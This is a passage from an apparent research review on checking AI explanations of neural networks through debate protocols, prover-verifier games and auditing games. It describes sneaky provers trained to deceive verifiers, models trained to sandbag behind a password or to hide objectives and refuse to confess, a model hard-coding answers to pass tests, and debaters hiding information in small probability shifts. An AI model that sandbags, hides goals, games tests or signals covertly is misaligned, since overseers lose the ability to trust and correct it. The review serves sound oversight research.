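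Suppose all 99 studies support a claim and the debate lasts one round, so ρ is about 2 and the initial reward is 1/4 of a point. Against an honest estimator, the prover gets only this reward. If the estimator falsely sets p to 0, the prover loses the reward. But to keep the draws consistent with p = 0, the estimator has to make half of the studies come out false in every draw, so its estimate for each study is about 50%. The prover picks any study and says its estimate is too low. The judge finds that the study does support the claim, and the prover gains half a point, so the estimator loses points by lying.

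Now suppose the claim needs 100 steps, all of them true, and the points stay the same. The dishonest estimator has to doubt each step by only 1%, so the honest prover gets 0.01 points instead of 0.25. Setting ρ to 100 would protect this prover but lower the guaranteed reward to 0.0001.

Soundness limits how much a prover can score by lying. For any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator keeps the prover's average score below s/ρ^(d+1) + η, where s is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that a more powerful estimator can make smaller. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable and full of subclaims that nobody can check. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, an honest prover scores at least 1/64 of a point, and one who lies on a tenth of the questions scores at most 0.9/64 + η. These bounds guarantee that honesty scores higher only if η is less than 1/640.

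The estimator in this proof only needs to give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the true answers. Its construction starts by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. Whenever a test available to the prover distinguishes the estimates from the true answers, the construction shifts the estimates to remove the difference. After a number of shifts proportional to 2^q, no such test is left, so the prover can't predict the direction of the remaining errors better than chance.

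The result is a logic circuit (a program laid out as gates) of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question and each gate may consult the prover. This size depends on q, the number of subclaims per split, and not on the length of the fully written argument, but it grows exponentially with q. With ten subclaims, two rounds and η = 1/640, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ gates for each unit of n, ignoring its unknown constant. With 99 subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10⁸⁹. The proof therefore bounds the critic's work in terms of the liar's, but by a factor that is enormous unless every split is small.

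The proof also doesn't show how to find this estimator, since each shift requires knowing the true answers. Training would have to find good estimates by other means. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, because the guarantee assumes an estimator that can adapt to a fixed prover. Even then, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular question.

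### A simpler protocol, and a limit

Li and colleagues removed some of these weaknesses in October 2026 with a protocol in which the critic needn't estimate anything. The explainer splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic then calculates ρ from the rule that combines them. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the explainer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the outcome, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

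For example, suppose a claim depends on one measurement being right and a majority of nine experiments supporting it, and the explainer says that the measurement is right and all nine experiments support the claim. The measurement adds 1 to ρ and the experiments add 9/5, for a total of 2.8. The critic picks the measurement 36% of the time and each experiment 7% of the time. If the claim is false, either the measurement is wrong or at least five experiments don't support the claim. Either way, the critic has at least a 36% chance of picking a false subclaim.

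The critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round, so a debate of d rounds exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, about 3,070 debates give a 95% chance of exposing it. By comparison, if each claim has 99 subclaims, the full argument ends in 9.5 billion small claims. The critic has to understand how the subclaims support the claim, but doesn't need to know which of them are false. The guarantee also applies to each question separately, and the critic can use the same strategy against every explainer.

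Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do much better. If the critic and judge can learn whether the final claims are true only by asking for human judgements, they need at least 0.9ρ^d judgements to reach the right verdict 95% of the time. An argument that splits into ten necessary steps in each of five rounds (ρ = 10, d = 5) ends in 100,000 claims, so they need at least 90,000 judgements, almost as many as checking every claim would take.

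This limit applies when human judgement is treated as a black box. Li and colleagues know of stronger protocols that inspect the judgement process, but find it implausible that these could work for people, because someone would have to read the code that produces a person's judgement. A neural network's code can be read, so when the final claims are about weights that both sides have, the limit doesn't rule out a faster refutation, such as recognising a hidden multiplication and running a primality test.

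*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) goes further and removes the critic altogether, leaving a single prover to convince the judge.

### Chains and votes in a network

None of these debate papers calculates ρ for an explanation of a network, so the figures that follow are an inference from the definition.

An explanation in which every step is necessary is a conjunction. An explanation in which a signal passes through ten components, each doing a specific job, has ρ = 10. If each job consists of ten necessary smaller ones, the next round also has ρ = 10. A single false step refutes the whole explanation, and a critic who doesn't know where that step is has to search through nearly all of them. Safety claims are often even more fragile. To show that no component ever sends a password to a stranger, an explainer would need a claim about each component, so ρ would be 10,000 for a network with 10,000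 components.

Many approximate claims are much more stable. Suppose an explainer says that 100 components each add one point to a score, and concludes that together they add at least 60. The conclusion would be false only if at least 41 of the contributions were missing, so ρ is about 2.4. A critic could test this by measuring a few components chosen at random.

Redundant evidence helps only if it supports the conclusion as a whole. Suppose an explanation has ten necessary steps, and each rests on a majority of nine tests. An estimator can still choose one step at random and doubt five of its tests. If we treat the 90 tests as a single set of subclaims, ρ is 10 × 9/5 = 18. The extra tests protect each step against a few bad measurements, but the explanation still fails if any one step fails. A stable explanation would need several separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion, such as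 an analysis of the weights, patching experiments and predictions about new inputs.

Those routes must also fail independently. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) point out in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that a judge who relies on independent evidence needs some reason to believe it is independent. This is a serious problem for circuits, because Geng and colleagues found that several common faithfulness scores often rank the same pair of circuits wrongly. An explainer could present nine tests that all have the same flaw, and calculating ρ wouldn't reveal it.

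Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to supply machine-checked proofs for precise, mathematical subclaims and having the judge use debate for the fuzzy ones. An explainer could similarly prove the fragile steps of an explanation and debate the others. At present, this would work only where the fragile steps are small enough to certify.

### Does it solve the original problem?

Beth Barnes, who led the human debate experiments, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in the original post. She had always regarded the problem as one of completeness, since a judge can avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that are large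 and fragile while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same. She noted that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

Her objection was to the definition in the 2025 preprint. The corrected version allows conjunctions, but with ρ = q, so the objection still applies in substance. In the debate about water pipes, the honest debater would have needed a stable argument that the water squirts equally far, and nobody has shown that one exists. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, and that arguments with more independent lines of evidence might have been more stable.

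Irving, a co-author of the protocol, agreed and said he hoped for more experiments with people and more datasets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau asked Barnes why the result shouldn't change people's views, and whether her concern was that the estimator in the proof is too inefficient to matter in practice. She answered that her main point was the one about the original examples.

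Barnes would like a protocol that distinguishes arguments in which the debaters could quickly locate a mistake, such as the proof of the primality test, from those in which they couldn't, such as the argument about factors. A judge could then accept some long, fragile arguments. For a circuit, an explainer might demonstrate this ability by finding faults that the critic has planted in altered copies of the explanation. This would help only if hidden errors in the original were about as easy to find as the planted ones.

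### What the explainer knows and the critic doesn't

The soundness guarantee assumes that both sides have similar abilities and knowledge, and it fails if the prover is much stronger. If the prover in the ten-interval example knows which subclaim is false, it can pick that subclaim, call its 90% too high and gain 0.9 points, profiting from a flaw in its own argument. When a commenter asked about this case, Irving replied that the protocol needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" condition, where A is the prover and B the estimator. He thinks the prover shouldn't be able to hide things if the two are similar models and the estimator can see the prover's context or thoughts.

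The protocol therefore works best against an explainer who is bluffing about a network that neither side understands, and less well against one who has planted a backdoor or seen the model misbehave. This is another reason to give the critic the training records, along with the explainer's experiment logs and earlier results.

The judge's errors can also favour the explainer. Another commenter pointed out that if people systematically misjudge some types of claim, the prover can steer the debate towards them, since the prover both writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue. Irving replied that debate is a shortcut to the result of a much larger evaluation, and that if biased judgements spoil that evaluation, the shortcut may not help. A debate about an explanation can end with an experiment instead of a human judgement, but the explainer can still steer it towards claims for which a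 biased experiment, such as zero ablation, gives the wrong result.

Holland and colleagues describe a problem that remains even when the judge reaches the right verdict. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge tolerates small errors in the probabilities a debater states. A debater can shift those probabilities slightly, always in the same direction, to convey information unrelated to the debate. Each shift is too small to affect the outcome, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together for persistent shifts, which would limit this tactic.

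An explainer can mislead more simply by making only true claims about one pathway, such as the income pathway of the loan model. It would win every debate about those claims. To prevent this, the judge would have to make the explainer defend the claim that no other pathway matters. That claim has a high ρ because it is a conjunction of claims about all the other pathways.

### Has anyone tried it?

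In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still say the central empirical question is how to use their ideas in practical training experiments. Li and colleagues, writing three months later, cite several experiments in which language models debated before a weaker judge, but none that tested prover-estimator debate. Their closest example is a method for training models in mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

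Existing experiments on ordinary debate provide little evidence about obfuscation. Irving thinks the studies since 2020 have been too underpowered to detect it. Barnes recommends using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and checking whether they nearly always reach the right answer rather than whether they do significantly better than a baseline.

Pfau suggested a dataset that would test how often stable arguments are available. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses one particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking its logic doesn't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue from what would make a proof natural in a textbook, and Pfau admitted that it is unclear what would count as independent evidence. The same problem arises when two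 mechanisms could have produced a network's output, but there the judge can run experiments.

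## What happens when AI systems write, judge and audit explanations?

Researchers have not yet tested debate rules for explanations of networks, but they have tested most of the roles in such a debate separately. AI systems have explained circuits, selected misleading evidence, checked each other's solutions and searched models for hidden behaviour.

### Agents that explain circuits

Khan and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent that writes and runs its own code can explain a circuit once it has been located. They needed circuits with known explanations to mark the agent's answers against, so they used 84 small transformers from an earlier project. That project had turned short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting into networks, then retrained the networks to look more natural while keeping each step in the same component. Khan and colleagues labelled each of the 163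 components with one of five roles and a short description.

One of these transformers takes a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the list c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP block marks each x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

The agent studies one component at a time:

1. It records the component's activations and summarises what it observes.
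2. It proposes a hypothesis, such as "this block detects x".
3. It plans an intervention, states which result would refute the hypothesis, and runs the test. For the x detector, it swaps the block's activations between x and other letters and checks whether the fractions change accordingly.

If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three per component. If none survives, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

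| Model behind the agent | Correct role | Description score (0–1) | Correct task | Code that ran without error | Soundness of test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

An agent that always guessed the most common role would be right 44% of the time, so the role scores are less impressive than they look. High description scores are harder to get, because two language models grade each description and only the lower grade counts.

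Khan and colleagues call validation the main obstacle because the hypotheses were usually reasonable. In a sample of 17 components that people checked by hand, the three stronger models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations, but their tests were weaker. In a transformer that detects spam keywords, one agent's hypothesis was that a block combines information from earlier words, but the block checks each word separately. The agent's proposed test was to alter the block at the spam words and measure whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the block matters, but not that it uses earlier words. GPT-5.4 produced the soundest test plans, but nearly half of its code failed.

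Skipping validation lowered the share of correctly described tasks by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and let it choose its own methods. It described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as their own agent did. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining four it guessed the task from examples without loading the network. A judge who reads only the final task descriptions can't tell which ones are based on experiments. A deceptive explainer can skip the experiments too, so the judge needs the experiment logs or the means to repeat the tests.

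The agents also tried to explain ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. Some of these components look important but have little effect because others can replace them. Claude described eight correctly and two partly, while GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small transformers, got seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that only accompanies the answer for a cause of it. One circuit is too little evidence to rank the models, but Gemini's result shows that a good record on small networks may not carry over to larger ones.

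This benchmark measures how often an honest explainer succeeds. It doesn't measure how much effort it takes to fabricate or refute an explanation, because no agent tried to deceive and no critic challenged the results. Deceptive explainers are a realistic concern, though, since language models have written misleading feature labels that an automated overseer accepted.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

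Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, studied a contest in which one side tries to deceive. The explanations are simpler than circuits. Each is a part of the input, such as a few pixels of an image, that is supposed to justify a decision. A classifier called Arthur receives only this part and has to name the image's class. Merlin chooses parts that lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana chooses parts that lead to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them chose the part, and may answer "don't know".

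Morgana is there to stop Merlin and Arthur from developing a secret code. Suppose each image shows either a boat or an island, always with sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, even though neither patch is evidence of a boat or an island. Morgana can exploit the code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, so that he answers "island". Once Arthur answers "don't know" to both sea and sky, Merlin has to show him the boat. Morgana's deception helps a judge who wants to know whether Merlin's explanations are genuine.

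The guarantee concerns precision, which is how often an input that contains the chosen part belongs to the class that the part is supposed to indicate. Let e be the largest share of inputs in either class on which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right answer, and s the largest share on which Morgana fools him. If both classes are equally common, then

precision ≥ 1 − e − r / (1 − e + r), where r = κs/α.

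The number α measures how often Morgana finds one of Merlin's convincing parts in an input of the wrong class, relative to how often Merlin finds one in an input of the right class. If e and s are both 5% and α and κ are both 1, precision is at least 90%. If Morgana is only a tenth as successful as Merlin, so that α is 0.1, the guarantee drops to 61%, not far above the 50% of a coin toss. The guarantee is weaker because her failure to fool Arthur may be due to poor searching.

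The number κ accounts for a particular pattern in the data. Suppose one class has six images with a single fish each and one image with six fruits, while the other has six images with a single fruit each and one image with all six fish. Merlin shows fish for the first class and fruit for the second. Each fish appears once in each class, so seeing one is no evidence for either class, but this code works for six of the seven images in each class. Morgana can exploit it only on the two images with six items. Here κ is 6, which would reduce the 90% guarantee to 71%. Wäldchen and colleagues can't currently confirm that κ is small for a real dataset, but they conjecture that Merlin would have trouble finding such patterns even where they exist.

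The researchers also tried to make Merlin hide discrimination. They used census data, but removed marital status and relationship because Merlin can use those to signal a person's sex. They trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature per person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. When Arthur didn't have to resist Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, which hid the discrimination. When Arthur had to resist her at least 90% of the time, Merlin showed the person's sex again despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped.

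An auditor could use their own Morgana to test a company's classifier in the same way. Morgana can search small inputs exhaustively. For example, there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of 14 census features. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on this method, notes that a full search is infeasible for larger inputs. The auditor then has to assume that their Morgana is about as capable as the company's Merlin. This test comes close to comparing fabrication with refutation, but α compares success rates without counting the work needed to achieve them.

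### Training a liar to strengthen the judge

Prover-verifier games use a similar contest to train language models. The best-known experiment, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely they were to be right. The prover was rewarded for convincing solutions that were right when it had the helpful role and wrong when it had the sneaky role. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds and then trained the prover against it.

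This experiment directly measures fabrication effort as the number of training steps a sneaky prover needs to make its wrong solutions as convincing as right ones. That number rose from round to round. To check the result, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to deceive, using three reward schemes. After the initial round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier a tenth of that size, two of the three schemes worked until round 4.

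Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a similar prover can easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

The sneaky solutions became subtler as the verifier improved. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might be wrong only in the step that turned a sentence into an equation. Over the rounds of training, people who had 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, although the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training against a judge therefore made deception take more effort, but it also made the remaining deception harder for people to detect.

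The helpful prover's solutions were easy to check, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. This kept accuracy at 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a prover trained much as in the 2024 experiment reached only 22.3%. The sneaky rewriter again needed more training steps in the second round than in the first. Nobody tested whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

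A verifier also has to know enough about the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had existing language models question each other without extra training. The verifier's verdicts separated reliable answers from unreliable ones on difficult chemistry and physics questions, but were close to chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that went beyond the verifier's knowledge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a person the verifier and separately bounds the risks of accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. It sensibly doesn't assume that the person's errors are independent across rounds, since someone who overlooks a flaw once may well overlook it again.

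To train a verifier of mechanistic explanations in this way, researchers would need many examples that they know to be true or false. School mathematics provides such examples because each problem has a known answer. Networks built from programs, such as the 84 in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, could provide some for mechanistic explanations, but a verifier trained on small networks might not recognise a false explanation of a large one. A mechanistic explanation must also reflect how the model reached its answer, which a checkable solution doesn't have to do.

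### Looking for what a model hides

The auditors in an auditing game act as critics, because finding the hidden behaviour refutes any explanation that implies the model is ordinary. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective in a model that exploited flaws in how it was rewarded. Later games have been harder for the auditors.

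In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models and asked which were sandbagging, which means performing worse in tests than they can. The red team, which created the models, had trained two of them to sandbag by convincingly imitating a weaker model, and these two did better when a password appeared in the prompt. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to attract suspicion.

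The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one model, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors couldn't tell which results to trust. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two models correctly.

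To win, the auditors had to convince a referee as well as guess correctly. They needed at least 90% confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging, at most 50% for each harmless model, and evidence that the referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The game is one of the few experiments to include the work of persuading a judge when measuring refutation effort. It gives only a lower limit on that effort, because 240 hours weren't enough for the auditors to win. Taylor and colleagues can't estimate how often auditors would fail in general, because the game had one team of auditors and ten models, including five from an easier practice game.

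Removing the sandbagging was much easier than proving it. Training each sandbagging model on one correct answer from the test restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. A developer who only wants the model's full abilities may not need to settle the dispute about its mechanism.

AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the auditing game. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the versions on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, and trained all of them not to admit to it. The agent could write up to about 25,000 tokens while investigating,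 and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

An agent that could only chat with the target model found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding a second model that wrote many varied text openings for the target model to continue helped most, raising the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the target model's activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on versions with the stronger training against confession.

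The agent's success rate varied widely with how the model had been trained to acquire and hide its behaviour. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs when the model had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% when the model had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On these hardest versions, no tool improved on plain chatting by more than about two percentage points. The stronger training used the same kind of rewritten conversations as the weaker training, but also showed the model its earlier confessions as examples of what to avoid.

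The tools often gave the agent the right evidence, but the agent didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. A critic faces the harder task when an opponent has left something out, because the critic has to think of what is missing.

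AuditBench gives the agent a fixed budget, so it measures how often that amount of searching is enough, but not how much more a harder model would need. The scoring also favors the critic, because one correct guess out of ten counts as success and the program that marks the guesses has the answer. A critic facing a real judge, who wouldn't have the answer, would also have to show which guess is right.

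Searching is easier when the critic already knows where the behaviour occurs. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two models hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They then compared the models' activations with those expected from a set of reference models. The features that stood out were 5 to 22 times as active in conversations that revealed the objective as in ordinary ones, and the texts that activated them most named the dessert. But the researchers had ranked the features by this difference, so they needed to know which conversations to compare. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method can confirm a suspected objective than that it can find an unsuspected one.

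In all these games, researchers planted the behaviours, often with a little extra training. Such training can leave traces that are easy to find, so behaviours that arise in ordinary training may be harder to detect. *Would this change your answer?* also says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help with natural ones.

### Measuring both sides of the contest

None of these experiments measures the effort of fabricating and refuting the same mechanistic explanation in comparable units. Kirchner and colleagues come closest, because they count the liar's training steps and test how well people detect the lies. But the people always had 45 seconds and no critic to help them, so the experiment doesn't show how much more time they would have needed as the lies improved. They were also checking mathematics, not a claim about a network.

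AuditBench gives some idea of how much work it takes to hide a behaviour and to audit for it. Hiding a behaviour took 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents, plus training the model not to confess, while the auditor had 25,000 tokens. These numbers can't be turned into a ratio, and they come from changing the network itself, which is a different task from lying about a network that somebody else trained.

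Khan and colleagues' circuits would suit a direct experiment, since how they work is already known. One agent could write a false description that passes a stated test, and a second agent, the critic, could try to refute it with a growing budget until a judge rejects the description. Repeating this with larger circuits would show whether the critic's share of the work grows.

### Making claims that can fail

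A judge can also make fabrication harder by asking for better evidence before any critic responds. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check is worthless unless it could refute the explanation. It cites earlier work on methods whose explanations stayed the same after researchers replaced a model's weights with random numbers.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) turns this idea into a standard for claims about what a model uses internally. Every favourable result needs a control that resembles the real test as closely as possible but lacks the thing the claim is about. Only the real test's margin over the control counts as evidence.

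The test case used multiple-choice questions that began by saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they hardly ever mentioned it when explaining their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still used the hint internally while writing the explanation.

In one model, a direction in the activations identified the hinted option very well, and editing the activations along it had a larger effect than editing them along a comparable random direction. Many researchers would have stopped there, but Eftekharizadeh repeated the procedure with the hint labels scrambled, so that the resulting direction could contain no information about which option the hint named. Editing along this new direction produced 61–76% of the original effect, so most of the effect did not depend on the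 hint's content.

This control requires little more than running the same procedure again, so a judge can demand it of every explainer. The standard also requires explainers to fix their methods in advance and use the final test data only once. A failed control leaves the claim "not established" but doesn't prove it false, because the model might use the hint in some way that the test missed. The critic no longer has to refute such a claim, but some true explanations will also fail.

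Passing isn't conclusive either. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real edits and the control edits differed in size, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the size difference, and left the criterion unchanged.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose changing how the whole field reviews its claims. They want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticism at any time, and guidelines based on what proves useful there. Their first suggested guidelines include testing explanations on randomly chosen data and running each method on a model with random weights. They also want a record showing which experiments, assumptions and other claims each claim depends on. A judge could use this record to see how fragile an argument is before a debate begins, and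 to calculate ρ if the record also stated how the claims combine.

Lan and colleagues compare their plan to the reporting rules that biologists adopted for experiments measuring gene activity. They warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tested it in practice. Neither their proposal nor Eftekharizadeh's standard includes a measurement of how much work it would add for honest or deceptive explainers.

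A shared standard also requires agreement on what it should test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that earlier work doesn't say what would justify choosing one criterion of faithfulness over another for a given use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers often write that a model "has" a concept when they have shown only that a probe can predict a label. If explainers have to state before the test which of these two claims they are making, they can't present the stronger one to the judge and then defend only the weaker one when the critic challenges it.
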